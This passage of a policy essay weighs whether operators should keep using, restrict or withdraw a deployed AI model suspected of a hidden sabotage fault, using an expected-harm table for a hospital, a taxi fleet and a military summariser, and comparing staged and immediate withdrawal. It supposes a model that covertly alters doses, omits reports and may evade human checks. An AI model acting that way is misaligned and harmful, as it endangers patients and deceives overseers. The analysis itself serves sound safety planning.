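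| | Hospital | Taxi fleet | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the fault is present (p) | 100% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Harmful acts per day if it is (a) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Harm per act (h) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Days until replacement (T) | 30 | 30 | 200 |
| One-off harm of stopping (S) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Daily harm without the system (L) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Sabotage harm a restriction prevents (e) | 80% | 50% | 60% |
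| Daily harm from the restriction (R) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| **Expected harm: carry on** | 1.5 | 6.2 | 15 |
| **Expected harm: restrict** | 0.6 | 3.2 | 10 |
| **Expected harm: stop now** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 25 |

The probabilities for the fleet and the summariser come from the earlier calculation of the chance of a shared cause. The hospital's probability is 100% because its own product has the fault whether the cause is shared or local. The taxis' 0.55 acts per day comes from the earlier assumption that a faulty car has a 20% chance of acting within a year, or about 200 acts a year across the fleet.

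For the hospital, restricting the model is the best option. A pharmacist compares every order with what the doctor wrote, which stops most altered doses and causes less harm than going back to the older ordering software overnight. Stopping use of the model is still better than continuing to use it without restrictions.

The taxis should stop, even though they are the least likely of the three to have the fault, because there are many of them and passengers can travel another way. With these numbers, stopping is the best option if the chance of a fault is above about 3%. Before the engineers ran their test, that chance was 10% (a 20% chance of a shared cause, times a 50% chance that the fault survived in the car's model). The operator would have been right to keep the cars in the depot without waiting for the result.

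For the command, stopping is the worst option. Its analysts would have to read everything themselves for 200 days, and they would probably miss more than the summariser hides. The command does better to keep the summariser and have a second model, from another developer, look for reports the first left out. This result is less robust than the one for the taxis. If reading by hand did only a quarter of the assumed daily harm, stopping would do 10 units of harm, the same as restricting. A command at war could therefore decide differently from one at peace about the same model.

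Comparing figures across columns requires deciding how many patient injuries equal a missed intelligence report. Each operator can avoid that question by comparing only its own three options.

The formulas also use averages, and averages misled people about the MAX. An official responsible for all the deployments might reasonably accept somewhat higher expected harm to avoid many failures on the same day. The restriction's effectiveness, e, is uncertain too, because pharmacists who check hundreds of correct orders may stop looking closely, and a model that hides its actions may find a way around the check.

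L is the number most likely to change when many operators act together. A hospital that stops alone can borrow staff or send patients to a neighbour, but it can do neither if every hospital in the region stops on the same day. Doubling the hospital's L from 0.02 to 0.04 would raise the harm of stopping from 0.9 to 1.5, the same as the harm of carrying on unchanged.

### Withdraw at once, in stages, or let operators decide

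Withdrawing the model everywhere at once removes the need to work out which deployments have the fault, a task that could take months. Staged warnings also tend to leak. An attacker who learns what triggers the fault could use it against operators who have not yet been warned, whereas an immediate withdrawal would leave fewer targets. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX supports this view, because the regulators that acted on suspicion were right, and US passengers flew for two more days on an aircraft type that China had already grounded.

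Even a simultaneous order would not protect everyone at the same moment, because the time it takes to stop a copy depends on who holds it.

The loss of shared fallbacks is a bigger problem for this policy. During the CrowdStrike failure in July 2024, some hospitals were diverting patients while emergency call centres were down. If a widely used model were withdrawn, its customers would all look for temporary staff and a rival's model in the same week. The rival might not have enough computing power to serve them, and if it did, they would all share a model again. Supporters can point out that hospitals coped with the CrowdStrike failure and that most of the services the study tracked returned within hours. But replacing a base model could take months, so that record is only limited reassurance.

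The second policy is to restrict the model everywhere immediately, then withdraw it in stages. Medical regulators and manufacturers already do something like this when patients depend on a product. In October 2026 Medline recalled its electric beds because of fire and entrapment risks. It first told customers to stop using beds they had not modified (CBS News, *Medline electric beds pose fire hazard after 2 deaths, FDA warns*). After an update on October 24, patients could keep their beds until repair or replacement, with restrictions such as plugging them in only to change position (Fakti.bg, *Fatal beds*, 2026). The same month, the FDA blocked imports of more Olympus endoscopes over quality violations but let hospitals keep using the ones they had if they worked properly (Daily Hornet, *FDA Blocks Imports of Olympus Endoscopes for Quality Violations*).

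Staging leaves the last operators exposed for longest, and restriction reduces that exposure without ending it. Suppose 40 hospitals use the faulty assistant and the region has enough relief staff for 10 of them to change systems every two weeks. The last group starts after six weeks. At the hospital's rates in the table, each hospital in that group would have an expected 2.1 serious injuries from sabotage during the wait if it kept using the assistant as before, and 0.42 under the restriction. Staging lets every hospital have relief staff when it changes systems.

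Part of the objection disappears if the developer warns everyone on the first day and stages only the withdrawal. Operators scheduled for later withdrawal can then add their own checks, or stop using the model early if they have a good fallback. The developer should start with products in which the model controls equipment and the operator can easily do without it, so the taxis would stop on day one.

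The policy depends on the restriction working, and here the bed is a poor analogy for an AI model because a bed can't conceal what it is doing. Medline's count of reported deaths rose from two on October 20 to seven by November 8. The added deaths may be older cases that customers reported late, so the increase doesn't show that the restrictions failed. It does show how incomplete the first figures can be when someone decides to leave a product in use.

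The case for letting each operator decide is that the table's three columns give three different rankings, and only the operators know most of the numbers. A government official can't easily judge how well one hospital's pharmacists would manage with the old software. Operators also sometimes act before regulators require it, as Ethiopian Airlines and Cayman Airways did when they grounded their MAX planes.

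Other airlines, including those in the United States, kept flying the MAX until the order came. An operator that stops loses income immediately, but if it keeps going, patients or other road users bear much of any harm. A small clinic may also have no one who can estimate the numbers, or may never see the warning. This policy is the most likely of the three to leave somebody exposed without knowing it.

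Letting each operator decide when to stop using the model puts less strain on scarce fallbacks in quiet conditions, because operators would probably stop at different times. In a panic, it could work less well than a planned withdrawal. If one frightening news report led every hospital to stop on the same afternoon, the richest would hire the available staff first, and nobody would reserve any for the hospitals that needed them most.

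A default rule could limit both problems. Every operator would have to restrict the model on the day of the warning and stop using it by a set date, unless it explained in writing why stopping would do more harm. The Pentagon's exemptions for Claude worked roughly this way. Restriction is a sensible default for an operator that has no time to calculate, since it was the best or second-best option in every column of the table. But it can't be the rule for everyone, because restricting the taxis would cause eight times as much expected harm as parking them.
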